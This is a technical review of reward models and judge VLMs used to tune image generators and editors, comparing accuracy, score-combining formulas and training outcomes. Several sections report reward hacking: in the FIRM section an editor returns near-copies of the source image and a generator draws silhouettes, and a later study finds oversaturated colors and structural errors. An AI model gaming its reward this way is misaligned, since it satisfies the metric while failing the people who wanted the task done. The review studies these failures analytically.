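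Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, m is 0 and τ is 0.1. The rejected image scores 0.4, and two assessments give the preferred image 0.7 and 0.8. Both assessments rank the images correctly, and their rewards, 0.953 and 0.982, differ by only 0.03. But a group-relative advantage divides by the group's standard deviation, so if these two assessments form a group, the one with the 0.8 score gets an advantage of +1 and the one with the 0.7 score gets −1.

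Training therefore makes higher scores for the preferred image more likely. In a later round, the choice may be between 0.8 and 0.9, and training again favors the higher score. The rejected image's scores fall for the same reason, and the process stops only at the ends of the scale. Bai and colleagues call this score polarization and show it in their plots.

A polarized judge can still rank pairs correctly, but it would have trouble ranking several good images in a group, because all of them would score near the maximum. The researchers do not test this. They show how the Bradley-Terry version's scores spread, but not its accuracy or the results of tuning an image model with it.

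### PD-GRPO: no reward beyond the margin

Their replacement is Pairwise Dual-Group Relative Policy Optimization (PD-GRPO). The judge assesses each image eight times. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean scores of the preferred and the rejected image, then

reward for an assessment of the preferred image = 1 if s⁺ − μ⁻ > m, otherwise 0

reward for an assessment of the rejected image = 1 if μ⁺ − s⁻ > m, otherwise 0

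The margin m is 0 for editing and 0.05 for generation, where more pairs are nearly equal. A correctly formatted answer adds 0.1 to the reward. The program then pools the rewards of all 16 assessments, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.

The eight scores used earlier to illustrate GCPO, Edit-R1's win-ratio method, show how the two differ. The means are 3 and 2, and the margin here is 0.

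| Image | Score | GCPO ratio | GCPO advantage | PD-GRPO reward | PD-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 4 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Preferred (twice) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Preferred | 2 | 0.25 | −0.44 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Rejected | 3 | 0.25 | −0.44 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Rejected (twice) | 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Rejected | 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.58 |

Under GCPO, scoring the preferred image 4 gets a higher reward than scoring it 3. PD-GRPO compares each score only with the other image's mean score. If that mean is 2, a 3 and a 4 get the same reward because both are above it.

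PD-GRPO can also stop correcting a pair sooner than GCPO, which continues until the two images' scores no longer overlap. Suppose the preferred image gets scores of 8 and 5, and the rejected one gets 6 and 3. The means are 6.5 and 4.5, so all four assessments earn a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero. Yet if each image were assessed only once, the order would be wrong one time in four, when the preferred image gets 5 and the rejected one gets 6. GCPO would continue to correct this pair. Bai and colleagues do not compare the two methods.

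### Accuracy and the treatment of ties

The table gives agreement with human choices, in percent. The first column is Qwen3.5-9B scoring single images without any training as a judge.

| Test | Untrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After PD-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, generation, without ties | 58.9 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
| GenAI-Bench, generation, ties count half | 54.6 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
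| MMRB2, generation, without ties | 59.4 | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| MMRB2, generation, ties count half | 53.5 | 62.8 | 63.9 |
| MMRB2, editing | 30.9 | 53.0 | 58.2 |
| EditReward-Bench | 33.8 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
| EditReward-Bench (EditScore's version), overall quality | 40.1 | 74.3 | 77.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and PD-GRPO added between 0.7 and 5.2 points. Part of the improvement comes from fewer ties. The untrained model gave both images the same score in 56.6% of the MMRB2 generation pairs, while TRM did so in 20.7%. On editing pairs, the untrained model scored well below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that ties count as errors. Fewer ties make a judge more useful for reinforcement learning, but don't necessarily make its preferences more accurate.

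Whether TRM beats RationalRewards in text-to-image generation also depends on how ties are counted. Without ties, TRM leads by 3.7 points on MMRB2 and by 1.4 on GenAI-Bench. When ties count half, it falls slightly behind on both. The RationalRewards figures come from comparing two images side by side, so neither set of TRM figures is exactly comparable with them.

Bai and colleagues leave RationalRewards and the scalar model EditReward out of their editing table. The accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for RationalRewards are 12 points above TRM's on MMRB2 editing and five points below TRM's on the much smaller EditReward-Bench. EditReward beats TRM by nine points on MMRB2 editing although, like TRM, it scores images one at a time. TRM does beat the specialized judges in the table, EditScore and FIRM.

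Bai and colleagues give a good reason to avoid side-by-side judging in training. When they reversed the order of the two images, Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice in 54.7% of the MMRB2 editing pairs, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so in 25.5%.

### Tuning generators and editors

The researchers then used TRM as the only reward in Flow-GRPO. For text-to-image generation, they tested prompt following with GenEval, the long prompts of DPG-Bench, and TIIF, which has short and long versions of its prompts. BAGEL is an open model that generates and edits images.

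| Generator | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.86 → 0.89 | 85.07 → 86.60 | 74.91 → 80.68 | 75.62 → 81.43 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 → 0.73 | 83.84 → 85.28 | 70.84 → 77.60 | 74.82 → 81.38 |
| SD3.5-M | 0.66 → 0.72 | 84.24 → 86.23 | 72.86 → 78.04 | 72.81 → 76.15 |

Every score rose, most clearly on TIIF. The researchers also report results for BAGEL trained with AlphaGRPO, an earlier method whose reward also splits a prompt into separate checks. With it, BAGEL scored 77.70 and 78.10 on the two parts of TIIF, about three points less than with TRM.

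These tests show little about whether the images became more attractive or less varied. The listed settings give the KL penalty a weight of zero, and leaving out this penalty reduced quality or variety in the original Flow-GRPO experiments. Bai and colleagues show sample images but do not measure variety.

For editing, they report the following scores. The last three columns are for the English part of GEdit-Bench.

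| Editor | ImgEdit-Bench | Consistency | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | 3.80 → 3.87 | 7.68 → 8.20 | 7.31 → 7.74 | 7.02 → 7.73 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 4.05 → 4.13 | 8.39 → 8.43 | 7.57 → 7.82 | 7.64 → 7.82 |
| BAGEL | 3.37 → 3.91 | 7.89 → 8.39 | 6.68 → 7.26 | 6.95 → 7.57 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 3.65 → 3.79 | 7.07 → 7.22 | 7.30 → 7.51 | 6.44 → 6.72 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | 4.30 → 4.52 | 9.10 → 9.14 | 7.63 → 7.83 | 8.20 → 8.33 |

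Image quality improved for all five editors, whereas it never improved with Edit-R1 or the other judges that Guo and colleagues tested on FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]. But the overall gain for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] is only 0.28, smaller than the gains reported for Edit-R1, EditScore and RationalRewards. The setups differ, but the comparison gives no evidence that checklists written for each image make a stronger reward.

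### The comparison with EditScore-72B

The most informative experiment compares TRM with EditScore-72B, a judge with eight times as many parameters. EditScore always assesses the same two aspects, semantic consistency and perceptual quality. Bai and colleagues used each judge to tune SenseNova-U1.5 under settings they describe as identical.

| Judge | ImgEdit-Bench | GEdit-Bench, English | GEdit-Bench, Chinese | Fall in reward spread by step 300 |
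|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 4.30 | 8.20 | 8.19 | – |
| EditScore-72B | 4.51 | 8.31 | 8.37 | 50.5% |
| TRM | 4.52 | 8.33 | 8.34 | 14.9% |

The last column shows how much the standard deviation of the rewards within a group shrank during training. Bai and colleagues regard TRM's wider spread as an advantage because it gives the algorithm clearer differences to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this view with a proof, for language models, that training is slow when the reward model scores a model's outputs almost equally, however accurate the reward model is.

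Yet the two tuned editors have nearly equal final scores, so any benefit from the preserved spread was too small to show. The result is better evidence that a 9B judge can replace a 72B one than that preserving the spread improves the editor.

One reason may be that dividing by each group's own standard deviation cancels an overall shrinkage. The same division can turn tiny fluctuations into large updates when a group's rewards are almost equal. This made training collapse late in the run when Kan and colleagues trained RubricRM, and they fixed it by ignoring groups with a standard deviation below 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. Bai and colleagues use different normalizations for different image models and don't list the one for SenseNova-U1.5.

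A wide spread in scores can also come from a noisy judge. Suppose the real differences between an editor's attempts have a standard deviation of 1 at first and 0.5 later. The spread in scores would fall by 50% for a judge without random error, but by only 15%, from 1.64 to 1.39, for a judge whose scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 1.3. These hypothetical judges reproduce both figures in the table, and the one that preserves more of its spread is the worse judge. Scoring the same images repeatedly would show whether TRM's spread reflects real differences, but the paper reports no such test.

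The case for the smaller judge also has limits. SenseNova-U1.5 already scored 9.10 out of 10 for consistency, which left the judges little room to differ. TRM also starts from a newer VLM than EditScore-72B, and that alone can affect results. When Luo and colleagues moved EditScore from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and used it as a reward for the editor OmniGen2, the editor's overall score was 6.89 instead of 6.68.

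Bai and colleagues compare TRM's accuracy with that of EditScore-72B using a single assessment per image. Averaging four assessments makes EditScore-72B much more accurate on its own benchmark.

| Judge | Instruction following | Consistency | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-72B, one assessment | 63.5 | 58.6 | 70.3 |
| EditScore-72B, average of four | 75.5 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| TRM | 78.6 | 67.4 | 77.3 |

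TRM keeps a small lead on two measures but falls six points behind on consistency. It still takes far less compute to run than four passes through a 72B model.

### ThinkRL-Edit: checklists from a separate model

Earlier in the year, *ThinkRL-Edit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had directly tested checklists as a reward for edits that require reasoning, such as showing the consequence of an event. It did this without training a judge. Gemini writes yes-or-no questions for each source image and instruction, and the open VLM Qwen3-VL answers them for every attempted edit. The share of yes answers is the reward for following the instruction. Qwen3-VL also scores consistency and quality.

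For comparison, they trained the same editor, a version of Qwen-Image-Edit, with ordinary ratings from 1 to 5 instead of the checklist. These are the results on KRIS-Bench, which tests edits that depend on knowledge.

| Reward | Instruction following | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 64.28 | 77.13 | 96.58 |
| Checklist | 68.04 | 78.81 | 96.51 |
| Checklist with preference grouping | 71.16 | 77.52 | 97.12 |

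The checklist added 3.8 points for instruction following without lowering consistency. Preference grouping trains only on attempts that all three measures rank in the same order, and it added another 3.1 points.

This ablation isolates the checklist's effect better than anything in the TRM paper, but the checklist also brings in Gemini's knowledge. If the instruction is to show an ice cube after an hour in the sun, a judge that gives a rating must infer that the ice should have melted, while a judge given the question "Is there a puddle of water?" only has to look for one. The gain may therefore come from splitting the task into questions, from a stronger model having worked out the answer, or from both. TRM writes its own questions, without a stronger model's help after training.

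A second ablation shows that, for these edits, the reward helped mostly by improving the editor's understanding of the request. The editor first reasons about the instruction in words and then makes the image. Training only the image-making part raised the instruction-following score from 59.68 to 60.79, while training both parts raised it to 66.82.

Yes-or-no answers can also miss faint changes, such as a slight color shift across the whole house. *VibeEdit* (2026), which tunes an editor with a similar list of questions, therefore adds a penalty computed directly from the pixels outside the edited region.

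## FIRM: how image models exploit the way scores are combined

Judges of edited images usually give several scores, and a formula combines them into the single reward that trains the image model. That formula can matter more than the judge. When Zhao and colleagues tuned an editor for FIRM (Faithful Image Reward Modeling), one formula raised its overall score on GEdit-Bench from 7.54 to 7.84. Another formula, applied to the same two scores from the same judge, lowered it to 1.06 because the editor learned to return the source image almost unchanged.

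### Describe first, then score

Zhao and colleagues observed that a VLM may overlook a detail when scoring an edit, yet mention it when asked only to describe what changed. To build training data for edits, they therefore had a VLM compare the source and edited images twice, first for obvious differences and then for details such as number, shape, texture and position. An evaluator VLM then used the resulting difference report, both images and the instruction to give two scores from 1 to 5. Execution measures whether the requested changes are there, and consistency measures whether anything else changed.

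For "make the red car blue", the report might state that the car is now blue and the house has one fewer window. Execution would then score 5 and consistency 4, the guide's score for a single significant unrequested change.

Because public editing datasets contain few bad edits, the researchers rewrote some instructions so that they no longer matched their images. The finished dataset has about 370,000 scores.

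For text-to-image generation, a language model turned the prompt into a checklist. A VLM with 235 billion parameters then went through the checklist and rated how well the image followed the prompt, again from 1 to 5. This produced 293,000 examples with images from five generators.

The two trained judges, FIRM-Edit-8B and FIRM-Gen-8B, both started from Qwen3-VL-8B. Their published prompts ask for a written analysis before the score, but supply neither a difference report nor a checklist. FIRM-Edit-8B reasons briefly and then gives a score, once for execution and once for consistency. FIRM-Gen-8B lists the requirements it finds in the prompt, checks the image against each and then rates the image. Its download page, VisionXLab's *FIRM-Gen-8B (gen_reward_sft)*, describes a "plan-then-score" pipeline, and in use the judge has to do the planning itself.

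### How accurate the judges are

Zhao and colleagues tested the judges on FIRM-Bench, a set of 807 human-scored cases. The table gives the average distance between a judge's score and the human one, so lower is better. The last row is for an imaginary judge that always answers 4, and was calculated from the published distribution of human scores.

| Judge | Execution | Consistency | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
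| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.69 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| FIRM (8B) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Always 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.04 |

Training improved both judges, but the result for consistency is weaker than it looks. Of the 256 human scores for consistency, 238 are 3, 4 or 5, although Zhao and colleagues describe the human scores as evenly spread. A judge that always answered 4 would therefore have a lower average error than all three Qwen models and come close to FIRM-Edit-8B. It would be useless as a reward, because it would give every attempt the same score. Average error is a poor measure of how well a judge ranks several attempts at one edit, which is what reinforcement learning needs.

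In generation, the error fell from 0.63 to 0.45 on easy prompts but only from 0.63 to 0.57 on hard ones. The 235B model that scored the training data is still better on hard prompts, at 0.52. The paper doesn't compare scoring with and without the difference report or the checklist, so it doesn't show how much those steps contributed.

### The editor that stopped editing

Zhao and colleagues used FIRM-Edit-8B to tune Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, a later version of Qwen-Image-Edit, with DiffusionNFT. Training ran for 150 steps, with 16 attempts per prompt. They converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and at first used their plain average as the reward:

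reward = 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency

The editor began to return near-copies of the source image. Under FIRM's scoring guide, an untouched image should get full marks for consistency, because nothing changed that shouldn't have. The guide explicitly leaves the success of the edit to the execution score. Zhao and colleagues concluded that consistency was much easier for the editor to raise than execution.

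They next gave execution a weight of 0.6 and consistency 0.4, which helped only partly. Their final formula, Consistency-Modulated Execution (CME), multiplies instead of adding:

reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

Three hypothetical results show the difference.

| Result | Execution | Consistency | Equal average | 0.6/0.4 average | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched source | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
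| Flawed edit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.432 |
| Good edit | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.792 |

With the equal average, the untouched source beats the flawed edit, even though the edit attempts the task. An edit beats copying only if its two scores add up to more than 1. The 0.6/0.4 average makes copying easier to beat, but an edit with 0.5 for execution and 0.2 for consistency would still lose to the untouched source, 0.38 to 0.40. Under CME, any edit with an execution score above zero beats an image that scores zero on execution.

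The researchers used the same judge to compare the formulas. Despite its name, GEdit-Bench's "semantic consistency" is closer to FIRM's execution score than to its consistency score.

| Reward | Semantic consistency | Quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Equal average | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6/0.4 average | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
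| CME | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

Another run, which used UniWorld-V2's reward and an untrained judge, also failed, scoring 4.06 overall. The editor that had stopped editing got the highest quality score in the table, probably because a clean source photo has none of the damage editing can cause.

This failure could happen even if the judge scored every image correctly. A judge that gives a copied image 0 for execution and 1 for consistency is right on both counts, but the formula combines those scores into too high a reward. FIRM-Edit-8B writes its reasoning before each score, and the collapse still happened, which counts against the idea that explaining a score is enough to stop reward hacking.

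The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the collapse. In the example, the good edit earns 0.80 under the equal average and copying earns 0.50, so an editor that already made good edits would lose reward by switching to copying. Zhao and colleagues report that the reward rose steadily only with CME, so in the runs with averages, optimization may have partly failed rather than simply led the editor to the highest reward.

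This could start with a group in which every attempt carries out the instruction. The attempts then differ mainly in consistency, so training favors the one that changed least. After many such updates, the editor may start leaving out requested changes too. The equal average does little to prevent this, because a gain of 0.1 in consistency always offsets a loss of 0.1 in execution. With CME, starting from the good edit, the same gain raises the reward by only 0.036, while the loss lowers it by 0.088. The gain also shrinks as execution gets worse, so moving towards a copy adds less and less to the reward.

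CME has other weaknesses. An edit that makes every requested change but ruins the rest of the picture scores 0.6, the same as an edit that preserves the rest perfectly but has an execution score of 0.6. The formula also has no term for visual quality.

### Silhouettes from short prompts

The generation runs failed differently. When Zhao and colleagues first rewarded only instruction following, long, detailed prompts caused no trouble, but the generator learned to draw black silhouettes for short prompts that only named objects. A silhouette of a bicycle follows such a prompt because it is recognizable as a bicycle and the prompt specifies nothing else.

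Their repair, Quality-Modulated Alignment (QMA), has the same structure as CME:

reward = instruction following × (0.4 + 0.6 × quality)

Suppose a silhouette scores 1 for instruction following and 0.1 for quality, while a realistic photo of a bicycle scores 0.9 and 0.8. With instruction following alone, the silhouette wins by 1 to 0.9. With QMA, the photo wins by 0.79 to 0.46. The researchers say QMA largely solved the problem, but they give no benchmark scores for the generator trained without the quality term. FIRM-Gen-8B's training data contain only instruction-following scores, so the model was not directly trained to judge quality.

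Short prompts may be vulnerable because they leave little to check. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) traces reward hacking to a related cause: the highest reward an image can reach differs from prompt to prompt. Some earlier tuning methods ignore those differences and use one constant for all prompts. Stopping training early can avoid the collapse but doesn't remove its cause.

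### Why the average in RationalRewards held up

RationalRewards also gives its scores equal weight, but neither of the editors Wang and colleagues trained with it stopped editing. Semantic consistency on GEdit-Bench rose from 7.16 to 7.75 for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] and from 8.00 to 8.74 for Qwen-Image-Edit. No experiment explains why this result differs from FIRM's, but the published details make some explanations more likely than others.

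The additional score for visual quality probably isn't the reason. On the 1-to-4 scale, a clean photo returned untouched could get 1 for following the instruction, 4 for preservation and 4 for quality, an average of 3.0. That is 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher than the 0.50 it would get under FIRM's equal average. The flawed edit from the earlier table corresponds to scores of 2.8 and 1.9 on the first two criteria, so even with 3.5 for quality it would average only 2.73, less than the untouched photo.

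The choice of training prompts should have made this problem worse. The first images for every prompt averaged below 3.0, so if copies really scored 3.0, they would have beaten that average every time.

The wording of the scoring guides is a better explanation. FIRM's consistency score does not depend on whether the edit succeeded, whereas RationalRewards gives full marks for preservation only if everything relevant is "accurately preserved or transformed as instructed". A car that is still red has not changed as instructed, so an untouched image could lose marks on two aspects. If it got 2 for preservation, its average would drop to 2.33. This is a conjecture, since Wang and colleagues do not report the judge's scores for untouched images. Running RationalRewards on a few hundred source photos would be an easy way to test it.

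The training setups also differed. Wang and colleagues trained only a small adapter, which limits how far an editor can drift. They also list thresholds for filtering groups by their average reward and spread. If the filter removed groups in which every attempt was already good, it would have removed many cases where only preservation was left to improve. Training length could matter too, but FIRM's 150 steps can't be compared with RationalRewards because its number of steps is unreported.

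ThinkRL-Edit provides further evidence that averaging scores does not always lead to collapse. Li and colleagues averaged their checklist reward with scores for consistency and quality, and their editor still got better at following instructions. But they found a milder form of the same bias. Consistency scores were high throughout, and training favoured edits that preserved more of the original image and followed the instruction less.

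Their remedy, preference grouping, would exclude unedited copies of the input image. A copy ranks first for consistency and last for instruction following, so the two scores give conflicting rankings of it against real edits. The method improved instruction following but lowered consistency by 1.3 points, as one would expect if the average had rewarded consistency too much.

### What the trained judges added

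To measure how much the judges contributed, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with untrained Qwen3-VL models and repeated the training. These are the results for editing.

| Judge | Semantic consistency | Quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.04 | 8.22 | 7.69 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.94 | 8.16 | 7.65 | 4.28 |
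| FIRM-Edit-8B | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

With FIRM-Edit-8B as the judge, the trained editor scores 0.15 higher on GEdit-Bench and 0.06 higher on ImgEdit-Bench than with the untrained 8B model. The lead comes from instruction following, which got slightly worse with both untrained judges. Quality rose by about the same amount with all three judges, although neither score in the reward measures it. Part of that rise may reflect a difference in test setup, because the scores for the untuned editor probably come from another paper.

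The 32B judge lowered the ImgEdit-Bench score by 0.07, so a larger general-purpose model was not a better reward. It was also no more accurate than the 8B model, with an average error of 0.90 on the editing part of FIRM-Bench compared with 0.87. In the RationalRewards experiments, the same 32B model also did not improve Qwen-Image-Edit on ImgEdit-Bench. Luo and colleagues conclude that even the largest open VLMs provide no effective learning signal for editing, although their run with a 72B model produced a small gain.

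Zhao and colleagues point out that the untrained judges gave higher rewards than FIRM-Edit-8B throughout training, and infer that these judges miss small unwanted changes. That may be true, but higher rewards alone would not harm training, because only the differences between rewards within a group affect it.

For text-to-image generation, they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Judge | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
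|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned generator) | 0.52 | 84.08 | 70.17 | 60.71 | 64.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.76 | 86.87 | 75.99 | 67.17 | 74.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.70 | 85.94 | 76.43 | 67.79 | 73.56 |
| FIRM-Gen-8B | 0.77 | 87.16 | 77.12 | 69.56 | 76.22 |

FIRM-Gen-8B gave the best result on every test, but the untrained 8B model achieved 73% to 96% of each gain. Of the two untrained judges, the 32B model is more accurate on FIRM-Bench, but it produced the worse generator on three of the five tests.

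### Reward hacking in an independent study

The FIRM results come from researchers developing their own reward, whereas Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that other groups had built. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images token by token instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards. The rewards were HPS, which predicts human preference; an object detector; ORM, a VLM that checks whether the image matches the prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector.

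The model mostly improved on measures similar to its reward and got worse on others. HPS led to garish, oversaturated colors, and its training run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but HPS still dominated and the colors remained unrealistic.

All four rewards also led to structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and one with visible errors for the same prompt. With ties counted as half correct, HPS was 53% accurate at picking the clean image, barely better than chance, and ImageReward did best among the existing rewards, at 68%. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A generator therefore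 loses little or no reward for such errors.

Their remedy is ArtifactReward, an existing VLM with an automatically optimized prompt for detecting unrealistic errors in an image. It preferred the clean image in 80% of the pairs, though it is unclear from the paper whether these pairs were separate from the roughly 200 examples used to optimize the prompt. The next table shows results for the 7B version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades.

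| Reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Tuning with HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above the untuned model's level but reduced the aesthetic gain. Across five rewards and two model sizes, adding ArtifactReward improved realism in all ten comparisons and lowered aesthetics in seven.

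Training with HPS raised the smaller 1B model's benchmark score for realism from 0.36 to 0.45, even though the structural errors persisted and the colors became less natural. GPT-4o's scores may reflect the general improvement over a weak starting point more than these specific flaws.

Hong and colleagues' results also show that a better formula helps only if the scores it combines reflect the error. CME works because FIRM's execution score already differs between a copied image and a real edit. If none of the scores changes when an image contains a third arm, multiplying them will not stop the model from producing one.

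## Does the written explanation matter? Reward models that leave it out

A judge that writes an explanation takes longer to score an image, and reinforcement learning uses only the score. The explanation could still be worthwhile for three reasons. It can be good training data for the judge because it contains more information than a bare preference. Writing it also gives the judge more computation before it gives a score. And people, or a model that rewrites prompts, can use the text. Only the extra computation requires the judge to write an explanation for every image it scores during reinforcement learning. Several recent judges therefore skip the explanation, and some are among the most accurate.

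### Reading the score from token probabilities

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniWorld-V2*, tuned image editors with an ordinary VLM that had no training as a judge and wrote no explanation. The VLM receives the source image, the edited image, the instruction and some requirements for that type of edit. The prompt asks for a score from 0 to 5. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program reads the probabilities p(k) of the six digits and computes the expected score:

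s = Σ k · p(k), for k = 0 to 5

Dividing s by 5 gives a reward between 0 and 1.

For one edit of the red car, the probabilities might be 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, which gives an expected score of 4.1. For another edit, they might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 3.7. If the VLM wrote only its most likely digit, both edits would score 4, and training could not use the difference between them.

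The researchers compared several ways of scoring with human choices between edits.

| Scoring method | Reasons first? | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLM writes a score | No | 60.8 |
| VLM writes a score | Yes | 62.4 |
| Expected score from probabilities | No | 74.7 |
| Expected score from probabilities | Yes | 63.4 |
| Probability of answering "Yes, the edit succeeded" | No | 67.0 |

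Having the VLM write its reasons first helped slightly when it also wrote its score, but lowered performance by 11 points when the program read the VLM's probabilities instead. The researchers suggest that the VLM's own text sways its judgment and draws its attention away from the images.

A simpler explanation may be that once the VLM has written an argument for a score of 4, nearly all the probability falls on that digit, so the expected score becomes as coarse as a written one. This would fit the gap of only one point between the two methods with reasoning. Averaging several assessments, as Luo and colleagues do with EditScore, could restore the lost detail, but the *UniWorld-V2* comparison doesn't include it. The drop may therefore come more from using a single rationale than from reasoning itself.

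The test is also small. All the percentages are whole multiples of 1/194, so it probably had 194 pairs, which gives each figure a sampling error of about seven points. The researchers don't report tuning an editor with the reasoned scores.

The direct scores worked as a reward. Training on them with DiffusionNFT raised FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] from 6.00 to 6.74 on GEdit-Bench and from 3.71 to 4.02 on ImgEdit-Bench. Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 rose from 7.54 to 7.76 on GEdit-Bench and from 4.35 to 4.48 on ImgEdit-Bench. In a user study, participants preferred the tuned FLUX editor to the original for both instruction following and image quality.

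Larger judges worked better. With a 3B VLM as the judge, the editor's results drifted from the source image, which the researchers describe as reward hacking. A 7B judge brought Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 to 7.66 and a 32B judge to 7.74. The last 0.02 came from ignoring groups with an average reward above 0.9 and very little variation, where every attempt had succeeded and the remaining differences were mostly noise.

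### The run that fell to 4.06

Zhao and colleagues tried this reward on the same editor when they developed FIRM, and its scores fell sharply, to 4.06 on GEdit-Bench and 2.75 on ImgEdit-Bench. Their paper also lists the 7.76 from *UniWorld-V2*.

In this run, quality fell from 7.86 to 5.05 and semantic consistency from 8.15 to 4.08, so the edits were both damaged and wrong. That looks more like the drift that the 3B judge caused in the *UniWorld-V2* experiments than the failure of the FIRM editor, which learned to copy its source but still produced clean images.

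Zhao and colleagues blame the scoring method, which they say gives noisy signals that don't match human preferences. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier success. The judge's size can't explain the gap either, because both teams used a 32B model.

Several differences in setup might explain why the results differ. *UniWorld-V2* used 27,572 edits from several sources, including text changes and edits to objects marked with a red box, and its judge received requirements for each type of edit. The FIRM run used 2,400 samples with prompts from a different dataset, ShareGPT-4o-Image. If its judge received only the instruction, it had less information for scoring the edits. The FIRM run also made 16 attempts per prompt instead of 12. Update settings might also contribute, because DiffusionNFT is sensitive to them. Leaving out the group filter is unlikely to explain the difference, because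 the filter added only 0.02 in the original experiments.

Untrained judges improved the editor in other FIRM runs, but those runs used newer VLMs, separate scores for execution and consistency, and FIRM's multiplicative formula. With so many differences, the comparison can't show that the missing explanation caused the collapse, only that reading scores from an untrained VLM doesn't work reliably.

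### Joint Reward Modeling: critiques only in training

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, use explanations as training data and leave them out when scoring. Their judge, JRM, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with two outputs. One writes a critique. The other takes the vector of numbers that the network computes from the images and the instruction, and converts it directly into scores for instruction following and visual quality. Training minimizes a combined loss:

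loss = (1 − α) · ranking loss + α · language loss

The ranking loss uses human choices and is a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss that allows for uncertainty in each score. The language loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a reference critique of the same edit. GPT-5 wrote that critique with the human score in its prompt. The weight α is 0.7.

Both losses adjust the same network. To predict the words "the house has lost a window", the network has to represent the missing window internally, and the scoring output can use that information. After training, JRM scores an edit without generating any text.

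Leaving out the written critique should make JRM much faster. After processing the images, a model that writes a 300-token critique needs about 300 sequential steps, which JRM skips. Yang and colleagues give no timings, so the actual speedup is unknown.

To find out what kind of text helps, they trained versions of the judge on the same 200,000 samples with different texts. The last two columns show how much the editor OmniGen2 improved when trained with Flow-GRPO using each judge.

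| Text in training | EditReward-Bench (EditScore's version) | MMRB2, editing | Gain on GEdit-Bench | Gain on ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Critiques shuffled between edits | 68.3 | 59.2 | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Critiques written without the human score | 84.0 | 68.2 | – | – |
| Critiques written with the human score | 85.1 | 69.3 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

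JRM scores 85.1% on EditScore's benchmark, well above Edit-R1 (78.2%) and the Thinking Reward Model (77.3%), which both write an assessment before scoring. A reward model can evidently be accurate without writing an assessment first.

The shuffled critiques made the judge less accurate than no text, so the benefit depends on text that fits the image. But the text doesn't have to be an explanation to help, since captions that described the edit without evaluating it produced about half of the improvement in accuracy. GPT-5 wrote both the captions and the critiques, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger model's perception of the images. The distillation control for RationalRewards doesn't rule out this confound either.

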